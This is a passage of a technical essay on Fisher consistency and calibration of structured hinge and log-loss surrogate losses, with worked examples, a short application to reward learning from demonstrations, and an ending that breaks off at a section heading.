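# Fisher consistency and calibration of structured hinge and log-loss surrogates, and what they imply for learning rewards

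## What does it mean for a training loss to find the right answer?

Structured prediction is the branch of machine learning that predicts objects with many interdependent parts, such as the grammatical tags for all the words of a sentence or a route through a city. A program learns from examples that each pair an input with an observed output. Training adjusts the program's parameters to minimise the training loss, which is an average penalty over the examples. Users usually care about a different penalty, so statisticians have studied when minimising the training loss also minimises that one.

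### Outputs, scores and costs

The same input can come with different outputs, because annotators disagree or because the input leaves out something that matters. The conditional distribution q gives the true probability q_y of each output y given the input. The model has no access to q. It assigns a real-valued score v_y to every possible output, and a decoding rule turns the scores into one prediction, normally the output with the highest score. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, use this set-up and stress that the number of possible outputs can be very large. For example, a twenty-word sentence with ten possible tags per word has 10^20 candidate taggings.

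The task cost L(y, y') measures how bad it is to predict y when the observed output is y'. The simplest choice is the 0-1 cost, which is 1 for any mistake. The Hamming cost is the fraction of parts that are wrong, so one wrong tag in a twenty-word sentence gives a cost of 0.05.

If we knew q, we could work out the expected task cost of predicting y:

Σ_y' q_y' L(y, y')

A Bayes-optimal prediction is an output that minimizes this sum. No prediction can do better on average, even with perfect knowledge of q. We write B(q) for the set of Bayes-optimal outputs, which has more than one member when there are ties.

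The right answer depends on the cost as well as the probabilities. Suppose a reviewer gives a film one, two or three stars with probabilities 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. Under the 0-1 cost, the best guess is one star. If the cost is instead the number of stars the guess is off by, the expected costs of guessing one, two and three stars are 0.95, 0.75 and 1.05, so the best guess is two stars, even though that is the least likely rating.

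### Why training uses a substitute

Choosing the parameters with the lowest average task cost on the examples is hard because the cost depends on the scores only through the decoded prediction. A small change in the scores usually leaves the top output unchanged, so the cost stays the same and its gradient gives no direction for improvement. When one output overtakes another, the cost jumps, so it is not convex in the scores. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) gives this lack of convexity as a likely reason why minimising the error count is computationally intractable for many classes of functions.

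*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves how intractable this can be for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Even when a very simple rule of the form "all of these features are present" correctly labels all but a tiny fraction of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that labels slightly more than half of the examples correctly. A constant guess already gets half. This is a worst-case result, and real data are often easier, but it means that no efficient method always works unless P = NP.

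Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss S(v, y), a function of the scores v and the observed output y that is usually convex in v. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, and standard algorithms handle such functions well.

Lin (2001), in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification*, objected to a common justification for surrogates, which is that a surrogate is an upper bound on the task cost, so pushing the bound down must push the cost down too. Lin argued that minimising an upper bound is quite different from minimising the original function, especially when the bound is loose. The objection seems right, because with noisy data neither quantity can reach zero, and an upper bound need not have its minimum where the cost does.

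### Fisher consistency

The relevant property is Fisher consistency. The term comes from parameter estimation, where, as Lin explains, a procedure is Fisher consistent if applying it to the whole population instead of a sample gives exactly the quantity being estimated. In prediction, that quantity is the Bayes-optimal output.

We need an idealised setting to define when a training loss finds the right answer. Bartlett and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a trained classifier: the sample is finite, the function class may be too small to contain a good one, and training minimises a surrogate loss. To isolate the surrogate's effect, they assume unlimited data and allow every measurable function from inputs to scores, which in practice means any function.

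Under these assumptions the problem splits into separate problems, one for each input. The expected surrogate loss of a score function f is an average, over inputs x, of the conditional risk

C(v, q) = Σ_y q_y S(v, y)

with v = f(x) and q the conditional distribution at x. An unrestricted f can take any score vector at one input without affecting its values elsewhere. So the way to minimise the average is to minimise the conditional risk at every input independently. A linear model has no such freedom: changing a weight to improve the scores at one input also shifts them at others, and the best fit is a compromise. With the restriction gone, a question about functions becomes a question about vectors. Fix q, find the scores that minimise C(v, q), and see what they decode to.

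Let M(q) be the set of minimising score vectors. In the formulation of Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, the surrogate S is Fisher consistent for the task cost L if, for every distribution q,

v in M(q) implies argmax_y v_y in B(q).

The condition "for every q" in this definition matters because a user does not know the noise in advance, so a guarantee that holds only for some distributions may not cover the user's data. The standard example is the Crammer-Singer loss, a hinge loss for several labels, which can fail when no label has a majority. The definition also assumes decoding by argmax, which is only one possible rule, and the same loss can fail with one rule and succeed with another. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) accordingly allows an arbitrary matrix of task losses and counts a surrogate as calibrated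 if some mapping from scores to predictions makes it consistent.

Some surrogates have no minimiser for certain q, because the conditional risk keeps falling as the scores grow without limit. Classification calibration, the pointwise form of Fisher consistency, does not need a minimiser to exist. It requires that, for every q, scores that decode to a suboptimal output cannot bring the conditional risk arbitrarily close to its infimum. This condition is usually easier to check than consistency, and according to *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (2021), the two are equivalent under suitable assumptions.

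All this concerns infinite data, but it still matters because of a theorem that Bartlett and colleagues proved for two labels. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if and only if, for every data distribution and every sequence of score functions, the error rate approaches the Bayes-optimal rate whenever the expected surrogate loss approaches its minimum. Without calibration, there are distributions on which training can drive the expected surrogate loss to its minimum while the error rate stays above the Bayes-optimal rate.

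### Two labels: the hinge and the logistic loss

With two labels, +1 and -1, a single score v is enough, and the prediction is the sign of v. Let q now be the probability of the label +1. Under the 0-1 cost, the Bayes-optimal prediction is +1 when q is above 1/2 and -1 when q is below 1/2.

The hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise, is max(0, 1 - yv). It charges nothing once the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Its conditional risk is

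q max(0, 1 - v) + (1 - q) max(0, 1 + v).

Between v = -1 and v = 1 both terms are active and the expression simplifies to the straight line 1 + (1 - 2q)v. If q is above 1/2, the line slopes down until v = 1. Beyond 1 only the second term remains, and it rises, so the minimum is at v = 1. If q is below 1/2, the same reasoning gives v = -1. The minimiser is therefore the sign of q - 1/2, which is the Bayes-optimal label. The minimiser is not unique at three values of q. Nowak-Vila and colleagues list every score from -1 to 1 as a minimiser when q = 1/2, every score of at least 1 when q = 1, and every score of at most -1 when q = 0.

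The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(-yv)). Differentiating its conditional risk with respect to v gives

1/(1 + exp(-v)) - q,

which is zero when v = log(q/(1 - q)), the log-odds of the label +1. The log-odds are positive exactly when q exceeds 1/2, so this loss also leads to the right label. (At q = 0 or q = 1 the score runs off to infinity, which is the wrinkle mentioned above.)

| Probability q of +1 | Right label under 0-1 cost | Hinge minimiser | Logistic minimiser |
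|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | -1 | -1 | -2.94 |
| 0.30 | -1 | -1 | -0.85 |
| 0.55 | +1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | +1 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | +1 | 1 | 4.60 |

So both losses are Fisher consistent, but only the logistic score determines q. The hinge score is the same whether a label is barely favoured or nearly certain.

The difference matters in practice when the costs change. Suppose that missing a +1 is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Predicting -1 now has expected cost 9q and predicting +1 has expected cost 1 - q, so the right rule is to predict +1 whenever q exceeds 0.1. With the logistic scores, moving the threshold from 0 to log(0.1/0.9), about -2.20, is enough to put the inputs with q = 0.05 and q = 0.30 on the correct sides. The hinge scores are -1 for both inputs, so separating them requires retraining on reweighted examples. Consistency is relative to a cost, and *Surrogate Losses for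 Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) accordingly defines Fisher consistency for one value of a cost parameter at a time.

Not every sensible-looking convex loss passes the two-label test. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss of the margin yv is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The hinge meets this condition because its kink is at 1. They also give a loss that is strictly convex and always decreasing but fails because it has a kink at zero. It equals exp(-2yv) for negative margins and exp(-yv) for positive ones. For every q between 1/3 and 2/3, its conditional risk is lowest at v = 0, which favours neither label.

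### Two things called calibration

The word "calibration" also has an older, more familiar meaning, which has little to do with classification calibration. Classification calibration is a property of a loss, whereas probability calibration concerns a model's predictions. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that, among the cases to which a model gives probability 0.4, the event should happen about 40% of the time. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes probability calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events that occur.

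Neither property implies the other. The hinge is classification-calibrated, but its minimising scores are not probabilities. Applying the logistic function to them does not fix this, because every input with q strictly between 1/2 and 1 gets the same value, 0.73. Conversely, if half of all inputs have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.1, a forecaster who always announces 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing a label. Probability calibration is also weaker than knowing the true conditional probabilities, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) warns against confusing the two.

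To recover the true probabilities one needs a loss designed for the purpose. Let S(p, y) be a loss on a predicted distribution p when the outcome is y. The loss is proper if, whatever the true distribution q, predicting p = q minimises the expected loss Σ_y q_y S(p, y). It is strictly proper if p = q is the only minimiser. The logarithmic loss, -log p_y, is the main example. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, show, its expected excess over the minimum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

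Σ_y q_y log(q_y / p_y),

which is positive unless p and q coincide. Compare the innocent-looking loss 1 - p_y. Its expectation is lowest when p puts all its weight on the most probable outcome, so it rewards exaggeration and is not proper.

*Composite Binary Losses* (2009) proves that a loss on binary probability estimates is classification-calibrated at every threshold between 0 and 1 if and only if it is strictly proper. The minimiser of the hinge loss meets only the much weaker requirement of getting the label right at the threshold 1/2.

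Minimizing a strictly proper loss over all predictors gives the true probabilities, which are calibrated. Minimizing it over a restricted class may give probabilities that are neither true nor calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single feature x and two equally common labels. For label 0, x is uniform between -3 and 1, and for label 1, it is uniform between -1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 when x is below -1, 1/2 when x is between -1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the best such curve is badly miscalibrated.

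### The two losses for structured outputs

Both binary losses extend to any number of outputs, with one score for each. The structured hinge loss is

S_hinge(v, y) = max_y' [L(y', y) + v_y'] - v_y.

It is zero only if the observed output y outscores every alternative y' by at least the cost of mistaking y for y'. With the 0-1 cost it is the Crammer-Singer loss; with costs between sequences and other structures, practitioners know it as the structural support vector machine or the max-margin Markov network. The log-loss, which conditional random fields minimise, is

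S_log(v, y) = log(Σ_y' exp(v_y')) - v_y.

This is -log p_y when p is the softmax of the scores, p_y = exp(v_y) / Σ_y' exp(v_y'). With two labels and the 0-1 cost, both formulas reduce to the binary losses above, with the difference between the two scores in place of v.

In the film-rating example, let the scores for one, two and three stars be 2, 1 and 0, and let the cost of a guess be the number of stars it is off by. If the reviewer gives one star, the three terms inside the maximum are all 2, so the hinge loss is 2 - 2 = 0. The log-loss is about 0.41, and raising the one-star score would still lower it. If the reviewer gives three stars, the hinge loss is 4 and the log-loss is about 2.41.

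In that second case the model predicts one star and the task cost is 2, half the hinge loss. The structured hinge is never below the task cost, because its maximum includes the predicted output, whose score is at least v_y. Nowak-Vila and colleagues add that this bound is generally far from tight and encourages a misleading intuition, which is Lin's objection in a structured setting.

Another difference is that the hinge formula contains the task cost L and the log-loss formula does not. Training with the hinge therefore targets one particular cost, while a single log-loss fit can serve many costs, provided that decoding uses the relevant cost.

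The same set-up covers learning a reward from demonstrations. The input is a situation, such as a map with a start and a destination. Each output is a complete plan, and its score is the sum of the rewards collected along the way. The distribution q describes how often demonstrators choose each plan in that situation, and it is spread over several plans when they are noisy or want different things. The task cost measures how far a plan departs from the demonstrated one, for example by counting the road segments that do not match. Maximum margin planning is based on fitting the reward with the structured hinge, while the log-loss models demonstrators as choosing plans with softmax probabilities. Fisher consistency is a guarantee about which plan scores highest, not about the reward values. With two plans and the 0-1 cost, the hinge sets the reward difference to 1 whether demonstrators take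 the favoured plan 55% or 99% of the time, while the log-loss sets it to 0.20 at 55% and 4.60 at 99%.

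## Why does the Crammer-Singer loss fail when no label has a majority?

For the 0-1 cost, the structured hinge simplifies to the loss that Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer proposed in 2001:

S(v, y) = max(0, 1 + max_{y'≠y} v_y' - v_y).

The Crammer-Singer loss is the amount by which the observed label's score falls short of exceeding the highest other score by 1. It is Fisher consistent when there are two labels, but not when there are three or more.

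### Three labels

Take an input with q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so that the best prediction is label 1. If all three scores are equal, every label falls short by exactly 1, and the expected loss is 1. Now raise the first score by a small amount a. When label 1 occurs, the loss drops to 1 - a. When label 2 or 3 occurs, the loss rises to 1 + a, because label 1 is now its closest rival. The expected loss becomes

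0.4(1 - a) + 0.6(1 + a) = 1 + 0.2a.

So favouring the best label makes the expected loss worse. Lowering its score by a is worse still, at 1 + 0.4a.

No other scores beat the tie. For any score vector, let t be the top label and g its lead over the runner-up. The loss is at least 1 - g when t occurs and at least 1 + g when anything else does, so the expected loss is at least

q_t(1 - g) + (1 - q_t)(1 + g) = 1 + (1 - 2q_t)g.

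If every label has a probability below 1/2, the expected loss is at least 1 whichever label scores highest. It equals 1 only when all the labels that can occur have the same score. This holds for any number of labels.

If q_t is above 1/2, the same expression falls as the lead g grows, until the loss on label t reaches zero at g = 1. Beyond that point the expression rises, because the loss on the other labels keeps growing. The minimiser is therefore (1, 0, 0), up to adding a constant to all the scores, for both q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and q = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), with expected losses of 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. As in the binary case, we can tell from the fitted scores that label 1 has a majority, but not how large it is.

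Raising one label's score increases the loss whenever any other label is correct. Starting from equal scores, raising it therefore reduces the expected loss only if that label has a probability above 1/2, however many labels there are. Under log-loss, with three labels and a probability of 0.4 for the first, the slope with respect to the first score is 1/3 - 0.4 at equal scores. This is negative, so raising the first score helps. Suppose instead that one label has probability 0.49 and 51 others have 0.01 each. Predicting the most likely label is right 49% of the time, but the Crammer-Singer loss is minimised by a tie among all 52 labels, and a random choice among them is right about 2% of the time.

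Changing the decoding rule cannot fix this. The distributions (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) have different best labels but the same minimising scores, so no function of the scores can pick the best label for both.

### Why the upper bound does not help

Lin's objection to upper bounds applies to the Crammer-Singer loss, as the numbers for q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) show:

| Scores | Expected Crammer-Singer loss | Error rate |
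|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 1.02 | 0.60 |
| (0, 0, 0), tie broken at random | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| (0, 0.1, 0) | 1.04 | 0.70 |

The third row has a lower bound than the first but a higher error. The expected loss, which is the bound, cannot fall below 1 here, so it gives no information about the error rate, which is never above 100%. Even with a majority label, the lowest expected loss is 2(1 - q_t), twice the lowest possible error rate.

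The last row shows that the loss can also fail without an exact tie. Scores of (0, 0.1, 0) decode to a wrong label, and their expected loss is only 0.04 above the minimum. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller positive number makes this excess as small as we like, so a training run that gets very close to the minimum can still produce a wrong label.

### The original results

Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods*, pointed out that taking the highest Crammer-Singer score is consistent if every input has a label with probability above 1/2, as Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015) note in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*. Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, then reviewed the common multiclass hinges for Fisher consistency and proposed changes to the ones that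 fail. According to Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020), in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*, Liu's result is that the Crammer-Singer loss is Fisher consistent if and only if every input has a label with probability above 1/2.

Later work calls this the dominant label condition, and Nowak-Vila and colleagues state it as a probability of at least 1/2. When q = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), every lead from 0 to 1 gives the same expected loss, so a tie (a lead of 0) is among the minimisers. If consistency requires every minimiser to decode correctly, the probability must be strictly greater than 1/2 when there are three or more labels.

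Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, explain the failure geometrically. Each score vector gives a point z whose coordinates are the losses on each label, and the expected loss is the inner product of q and z. Minimising it means sliding a plane perpendicular to q until it just touches the set of achievable points. If the set has a corner, planes with many different tilts touch it there, so the same point minimises the expected loss for all the corresponding distributions. This does no harm if all those distributions have the same most probable label.

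For the Crammer-Singer loss with three labels, equal scores produce the point z = (1, 1, 1), which is a corner. The planes touching this corner include those for the distributions (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, 0), and therefore those for every mixture of the three. These mixtures are exactly the distributions in which no label has probability above 1/2, and the best label differs among them.

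Tewari and Bartlett show that smoothing the kink in the hinge does not fix this failure. If we replace the hinge inside the Crammer-Singer loss with any smooth convex function that slopes down at zero, the loss still has a corner, because the corner comes from taking the maximum over rival labels.

### Hinges that add up the rivals

Two other well-known multiclass hinges use a sum where the Crammer-Singer loss uses a maximum. The Weston-Watkins hinge adds up the shortfalls against all the rivals:

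S_WW(v, y) = Σ_{y'≠y} max(0, 1 + v_y' - v_y).

The Lee-Lin-Wahba hinge penalises each wrong label according to its own score, and requires the scores to sum to zero:

S_LLW(v, y) = Σ_{y'≠y} max(0, 1 + v_y'), with Σ_y v_y = 0.

These are the minimising scores for three distributions. In the first two columns of scores, adding a constant to a whole vector changes nothing.

| q | Crammer-Singer | Weston-Watkins | Lee-Lin-Wahba |
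|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, -1, -1) |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, -1, -1) |
| (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, -1, -1) |

The Weston-Watkins hinge gets the second distribution right but not the third, where it leaves the best label tied with the runner-up. With three labels, this happens whenever the best label has probability below 1/2 and the runner-up has probability above 1/3. So Weston-Watkins is also inconsistent for the 0-1 cost, though it fails on fewer distributions than Crammer-Singer. It still keeps some information about the ranking, since according to *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions* (2020), it is calibrated for a cost defined on rankings of the labels that allow ties. Smoothing does help here, as Tewari and Bartlett show that squaring each hinge term makes the Weston-Watkins loss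 consistent for the 0-1 cost.

The Lee-Lin-Wahba hinge is consistent as it stands. To see why, write its conditional risk as

Σ_y (1 - q_y) max(0, 1 + v_y).

With K labels, the quantities 1 + v_y must add up to K. Each unit given to label y adds 1 - q_y to the expected loss, so the loss is smallest when the most probable label gets all K units. Its score is then K - 1 and every other score is -1.

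The exact shape of the hinge matters here. Zhang's *An Infinity-sample Theory for Multi-category Large Margin Classification* generalised the construction by replacing the hinge with other convex functions φ, requiring only that φ be bounded below and have negative slope at zero. Tewari and Bartlett show that this condition is too weak with the counterexample φ(t) = max(1 - 2t, 2 - t, 0), which meets it but has an extra kink at t = -1. For q = (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) the minimiser is (1, 1, -2), which ties the best label with the second best. Tewari and Bartlett credit Zhang's 2004 paper with a sufficient condition, which also requires φ to be differentiable at every t ≤ 0. The ordinary hinge satisfies it because its only kink is at t = 1.

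Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016), in *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*, tested a loss that keeps the Lee-Lin-Wahba penalties but takes their maximum, and found that it is no longer consistent. All the scores are zero at the minimum unless some label has a probability above (K - 1)/K. For three labels this threshold is 2/3, which is even stricter than a majority. I read this as further evidence that taking the maximum causes the inconsistency.

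### Forty, thirty, thirty in practice

Doğan and colleagues also ran an experiment with the same noise as in our example. They placed points on a circle, divided the circle into three unequal sectors with one label each, and then reassigned 90% of the labels at random, so within each sector the correct label had probability 0.4 and the other two had 0.3 each. They trained linear classifiers on 500 points, with regularisation strengths that varied by a factor of 10,000.

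The Crammer-Singer classifier performed at chance level at every setting. The Weston-Watkins classifier did well when the regularisation was strong enough. The Lee-Lin-Wahba classifier did poorly, as it had on a noiseless version of the task. Its loss requires a particular score for each label separately, and linear functions of two coordinates cannot produce all those scores at once, even though they can represent the correct sectors. Consistency assumes unrestricted score functions, so it does not guarantee good performance here.

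Regularisation cannot fix the Crammer-Singer loss either. Doğan and colleagues prove that no schedule for adjusting its strength to the amount of data makes the classifier approach the lowest possible error rate on every distribution. When no label has a majority, the all-zero solution minimises both the loss and the regulariser's penalty on large weights, so changing the balance between them has no effect. The Weston-Watkins classifier, by contrast, does approach the lowest error rate with suitable Gaussian kernels and very strong regularisation, because it then becomes a form of kernel density estimation.

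### Why the consistent hinge does not scale

In structured problems, a single label rarely has a majority. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to the best tag for each word in a twenty-word sentence, and errors are independent. The most probable complete tagging then has probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. So under the 0-1 cost on whole taggings, even a fairly easy sentence fails the majority condition.

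The Lee-Lin-Wahba hinge would handle this distribution correctly, but it has too many terms to compute. With ten possible tags per word, it has a separate term for nearly every one of the 10^20 taggings. Computing the Crammer-Singer loss requires only the highest-scoring rival. When scores add up over words and neighbouring pairs of words, the Viterbi algorithm finds the highest-scoring sequence without listing every one. Nowak-Vila and colleagues give its running time as on the order of M R² for M positions and R possible symbols, which is about 2,000 steps here.

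A similar algorithm can compute the log-loss's sum of exponentials over all taggings one word at a time, because the exponential of a sum is a product. The hinge instead clips each total at zero, which prevents this factoring. Sums of word and pair scores also cannot produce the hinge's minimiser, which gives the best tagging a score of 10^20 - 1 and every other tagging a score of -1.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues list one more consistent hinge, the simplex-coding support vector machine, but it also sums over labels and does not extend naturally to structured outputs. Among these generalisations of the binary hinge, only the Crammer-Singer loss, which uses a maximum over labels, is practical for very large output spaces, but it is not consistent.

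### What the Crammer-Singer loss is consistent for

The tie is the right output for a different problem, in which the predictor may abstain, if we read a tie as abstaining. Suppose a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, a correct one has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of α. Predicting the most probable label has an expected loss of 1 - max_y q_y, so predicting is worthwhile only if that label has a probability of at least 1 - α. With α = 1/2, the best policy is to predict a label that has a majority and abstain when there is none. For q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), predicting has an expected loss of 0.4, which is lower than the 0.5 for abstaining. For q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), predicting has an expected loss of 0.6, so it is better to abstain.

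This is the distinction that the Crammer-Singer scores preserve. At the minimum, the lead of the top label is 1 if it has a majority and 0 if no label does. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore change only the decoding rule: predict the top label if its lead exceeds a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and abstain otherwise. They prove that the excess cost of this rule, compared with the best policy, is at most

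(excess expected Crammer-Singer loss) / (2 min(τ, 1 - τ)).

At τ = 1/2 the denominator is 1, so a fit within 0.02 of the lowest expected loss gives decisions within 0.02 of the lowest expected cost. Ordinary decoding goes wrong because it ignores this threshold. It predicts the highest-scoring label even when that label leads by only 0.001, which is much closer to 0, the value that calls for abstaining.

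Ramaswamy and colleagues extend the loss to any abstention cost α from 0 to 1/2. For example, α = 0.2 suits a diagnostic test that should name an illness only with 80% confidence. The researchers suspect that costs above 1/2 are fundamentally harder. Up to 1/2, the predictor only has to check whether some label's probability exceeds 1 - α, since at most one label can pass. Above 1/2, several labels may pass, and the predictor has to find the most probable one. Once α exceeds (K - 1)/K, abstaining is never optimal, so the problem becomes ordinary prediction.

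The difference in difficulty also shows in how many scores a model has to output. For α = 1/2, there is a consistent convex loss that needs only log₂ K scores, or 10 for 1,024 labels. A consistent convex loss for ordinary prediction needs at least K - 1, or 1,023.

Abstaining is often undesirable when predicting whole structures, though. In the tagging example, the best complete tagging has probability 0.36, so a predictor with α = 1/2 should decline to tag the sentence. Yet that tagging gets 95% of the words right on average, for an expected Hamming loss of only 0.05.

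## For which task costs and kinds of noise is the structured hinge consistent?

The Crammer-Singer loss is not consistent for the 0-1 cost, which treats every mistake alike. People who predict sequences or routes usually prefer a cost that grades mistakes by size, and the structured hinge might be consistent for such a cost. Nowak-Vila and colleagues showed that it is consistent under any noise for a few costs. Most common costs lack this guarantee, although for many of them the hinge is still consistent on inputs where one output has more than half the probability.

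### A condition on every three outputs

Suppose that the cost is symmetric, so that L(y, y') = L(y', y), and that it is zero only when the two outputs are the same. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that with more than two outputs the structured hinge can be consistent only if L passes two tests. It must be a distance, which means that it also obeys the triangle inequality: going from one output to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. And for every three outputs y1, y2 and y3 there must be an output z with

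L(y1, y2) = L(y1, z) + L(z, y2),

L(y1, y3) = L(y1, z) + L(z, y3),

L(y2, y3) = L(y2, z) + L(z, y3).

In other words, z lies between each pair. Such a point is called a median of the three, and it can be one of them. For example, on a five-star rating scale, the median of one, two and five stars is two stars.

The 0-1 cost is a distance, but it fails the second test when there are three or more labels, because any two different labels are at distance 1. If z is y2, the second equation becomes 1 = 1 + 1. If z is a fourth label, all three become 1 = 1 + 1.

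The reason for the condition is geometric. An output's prediction region is the set of distributions q for which it is Bayes-optimal. A score vector's score region is the set of distributions for which it minimises the expected hinge loss. For the hinge to be consistent, every score region must fit inside some prediction region, since otherwise one score vector would have to decode to two different outputs. Every corner of a prediction region must therefore also be a corner of a score region. Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that the only possible corners of score regions are the distributions that put all the probability on one output or split it evenly between two.

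With three labels and the 0-1 cost, the three prediction regions meet at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is neither a certain label nor an even split between two labels. This corner disappears if one output lies exactly between the other two, which moves the meeting point to an even split between those two. It also disappears if a fourth output lies between all three, because that output is then the best prediction in the middle of the triangle.

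### Distances along a tree

The main positive result is that the structured hinge is consistent when the outputs are the nodes of a tree and L is the length of the path between two outputs. A tree is a network with exactly one path between any two nodes. Every three nodes of a tree have a median, because the three paths between them meet at a node.

The most useful example is a rating scale, where the tree is a single chain. Predicting a position on such a scale is called ordinal regression, and the usual cost is the absolute difference between the predicted and true ratings. The steps between adjacent ratings can be unequal. The table below uses the earlier film example, in which one, two and three stars have probabilities 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35.

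| Scores for one, two and three stars | Decoded rating | Expected hinge loss | Expected task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, -1, -2) | one | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| (-1, 0, -1) | two | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| (-2, -1, 0) | three | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| (0, 0, 0) | random | 1.75 | 0.92 |

No rating has a majority here, yet the hinge loss is lowest for scores that pick the best guess, two stars. Tied scores, which minimise the Crammer-Singer loss for such a distribution, have a higher hinge loss than scores that pick two stars.

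In the first three rows the score of each rating is minus its distance from the decoded one, and the expected hinge loss is exactly twice the expected task cost. This holds for any distance. If v_y' = -L(z, y') for some output z, the hinge loss on an observed output y is

max_y' [L(y', y) - L(z, y')] + L(z, y).

By the triangle inequality, the maximum is at most L(z, y), and it reaches this value at y' = z. The loss is therefore 2L(z, y), exactly twice the task cost. The hinge fails when some other scores, which do not correspond to any prediction, have a lower expected loss, as tied scores do under the 0-1 cost when there is no majority.

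### The minimal expected loss as a transport problem

Let H_L(q) be the lowest expected task cost under q, and H_M(q) the lowest expected hinge loss. The copies show that H_M is at most 2H_L for any distance. To find out when H_M equals 2H_L, we need a formula for H_M.

The maximum in the hinge loss has the same value if we take it over random choices of y', with probabilities Γ(y'|y). The expected loss for scores v is then the maximum over Γ of

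Σ_y,y' q_y Γ(y'|y) L(y, y') + Σ_y' v_y' [Σ_y q_y Γ(y'|y) - q_y'].

The scores appear only in the second sum. If any of the brackets is not zero, a suitable choice of v drives the expression down without limit. By linear programming duality we can swap the order of the minimum over v and the maximum over Γ, which leaves only the choices of Γ that make every bracket zero. Writing Q(y, y') for q_y Γ(y'|y) gives the formula of Nowak-Vila and colleagues:

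H_M(q) = max_Q Σ_y,y' L(y, y') Q(y, y'),

where Q ranges over the non-negative tables whose rows and columns both sum to q. Such a table is called a coupling. It describes two random outputs that each have distribution q but may depend on each other in any way. Optimal transport normally looks for the cheapest coupling of two distributions. Here we couple q with itself and look for the most expensive one, which keeps the two outputs as far apart as possible on average.

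For the 0-1 cost and q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), some coupling never pairs a label with itself, so H_M = 1, which is less than 2H_L = 1.2. If one label instead has probability 0.6, every coupling pairs that label with itself with probability at least 0.2, so H_M = 0.8, which equals 2H_L.

By the triangle inequality, L(y, y') is at most L(y, z) + L(z, y') for any output z. Averaging over a coupling shows that H_M(q) is at most twice the expected cost of predicting z. So H_M(q) = 2H_L(q) exactly when we can pair up the probability so that a Bayes-optimal z lies between the two members y and y' of every pair, meaning that L(y, y') = L(y, z) + L(z, y').

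On a tree this is always possible. Removing the best node z splits the tree into branches, and no branch has a probability above 1/2, since otherwise a step into that branch would lower the expected cost. We can therefore pair the probability in each branch with probability outside it, and every path from one branch to another goes through z. (The published proof takes a different route, through the corners of a polytope.)

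The same argument works for any distance when an output z has a probability of at least 1/2, because we can pair all the other outputs with z. This is the partial result of Nowak-Vila and colleagues, which extends Liu's theorem from the 0-1 cost to every distance.

The condition H_M = 2H_L gives consistency because distributions that share optimal scores also share a Bayes-optimal output, so some decoding rule works. To see this, suppose that the same scores v minimise the expected hinge loss for two distributions q and r. For fixed v, the expected loss is linear in the distribution. It equals H_M at q and r and is never below it. Since H_M is a minimum of linear functions, it is concave, so it cannot fall below the expected loss between q and r. The two are therefore equal there, which makes H_M, and hence H_L, linear between q and r. An output that is Bayes-optimal at the midpoint has an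 expected cost that is also linear, never below H_L, and equal to H_L at the midpoint. The expected cost must then equal H_L at both ends, so the output is Bayes-optimal for both q and r. The same argument works with any positive constant in place of 2.

Decoding by the highest score also works if the best output z is unique and has positive probability. The hinge loss on z is then zero at the minimum, so z outscores every alternative by at least the cost between them.

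The proviso matters on trees with branches. Suppose annotators label photographs as beagle, poodle or terrier, and the program may also answer "dog", at distance 1/2 from each breed. When no breed has a majority, "dog" is the best answer, just as abstaining is when its penalty is 1/2. But if the annotators never use the label "dog", nothing in the training data raises its score. For breed probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), scores of 0 for each breed and -10 for "dog" reach the minimal hinge loss of 1, yet choosing the highest-scoring label gives a breed. Nowak-Vila and colleagues state their theorem for highest-score decoding without this exception. A rule that reads a tie between breeds as "dog" avoids the problem. The problem does not arise on a rating scale, because a unique best rating always has positive probability.

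### Which common costs pass

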